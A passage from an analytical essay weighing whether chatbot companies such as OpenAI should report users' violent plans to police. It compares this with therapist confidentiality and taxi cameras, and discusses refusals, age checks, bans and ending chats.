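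The third concerns what a customer is promised to begin with. A therapist owes patients confidentiality, usually explains its limits at the first meeting, and can lose a licence for breaking it. Warning others about a patient is an exception to that strong rule. Chatbot companies owe users no comparable confidentiality, so a duty to report would not be an exception to any such protection.

Much of the dispute comes down to how many dangerous people would go quiet. Suppose that 100 people a year tell a chatbot about a real plan to kill someone. Without referrals, the chatbot talks 10 of them out of it. With referrals, the police stop 30, and the chatbot talks round a tenth of the other 70, which makes 37 in all. If a share s of the 100 keep their plans to themselves because they fear a report, the number falls to

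37 × (1 − s)

Referrals prevent more attacks than secrecy until s reaches 1 − 10/37, or about 73%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they suggest that referring people like Zhou would lead to more deaths only if self-censorship were widespread. The calculation leaves out everyone who was never going to hurt anyone. They far outnumber the 100, and some would lose a place to say frightening things aloud.

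On this evidence, the case for reporting a detailed plan against an identifiable person is strong, whether or not the law requires it. The case for OpenAI's looser criteria is weaker, because it depends on how many of the 200 referrals were mistaken and what the police did to those people, and the company has published neither. OpenAI could also explain the limits of confidentiality early, as therapists do. When a conversation turns to violence, a short notice that staff may read it would be fairer to someone who thinks of the chatbot as a diary, though it would also discourage some people from talking.

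### How far the comparison with cameras holds

Slashing a taxi seat is itself the offence, so a camera that deters the rider prevents the damage. When someone types a threat into a chatbot, the danger in most cases is something the customer might do later, somewhere else. A customer who knows that staff may read the conversation can stop typing but keep the plan. Deterrence, the main benefit that supporters of cameras want, would then deprive the police of a warning without making the victim any safer.

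The comparison works better where the message itself is the wrongdoing, as when someone asks for malware or uploads images of child abuse. Intent hardly matters in these cases, and software can detect them very accurately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images. About 84% came from matching uploads against known images. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports. US law requires companies to report child abuse images, so nobody has to judge how dangerous the customer seems.

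Violent talk is much harder to sort. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. A reviewer has to work out whether "I could kill him" is a figure of speech, a line from a novel or a plan. This is similar to a driver judging a passenger's mood, which was one of the tasks cameras did worst.

Chatbot bans are also easier to evade than driverless taxi bans. Waymo knows a rider's name and payment details, and only a few companies offer driverless rides in any city. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had two ChatGPT accounts. A banned user can switch to another chatbot, or run a freely available model on a home computer, where no company can monitor them. Criminologists found that cameras displaced less crime than sceptics had feared, but opening another website takes less effort than moving to another car park. Because one person can hold several accounts,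 Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts belong to a smaller, unknown number of people.

Unlike a taxi's cameras, which cannot stop a passenger from spilling coffee, a chat service can prevent some harm by refusing a request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. A mistaken refusal does very little harm to an innocent customer. Most of OpenAI's October changes rely on refusal. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks or describe how the attackers got their weapons. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". ChatGPT therefore does not have to guess at intent, but it also refuses historians.

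OpenAI will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when nothing suggests a violent motive. It has to guess customers' ages, and it moves people into the teenage version based on signals such as their behaviour. An adult it misjudges can correct the mistake in a few minutes by proving their age through an outside firm, Persona, much as young-looking adults can when Waymo questions them. OpenAI has not published how often it misjudges adults.

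Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from feeding an obsession, and an automatic system can do it when no reviewer is free. But a tavern keeper worried about a regular's temper would not simply cut off contact. Ending the chat also prevents ChatGPT from calming people and guiding them towards help, which OpenAI has long said it wants ChatGPT to do. For people who seek images of child abuse, the company has tried to combine interruption with help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, describes interventions that interrupt the behaviour and point people towards help. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that the penalties start with a warning and may lead to a temporary suspension and then permanent removal.

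OpenAI could test which approach works better for chats about violence by ending some flagged chats, having ChatGPT stay and offer a helpline in similar ones, and comparing how often each group of customers returns to the subject. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that, with "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including the number of chats that ChatGPT ends or any error rate.
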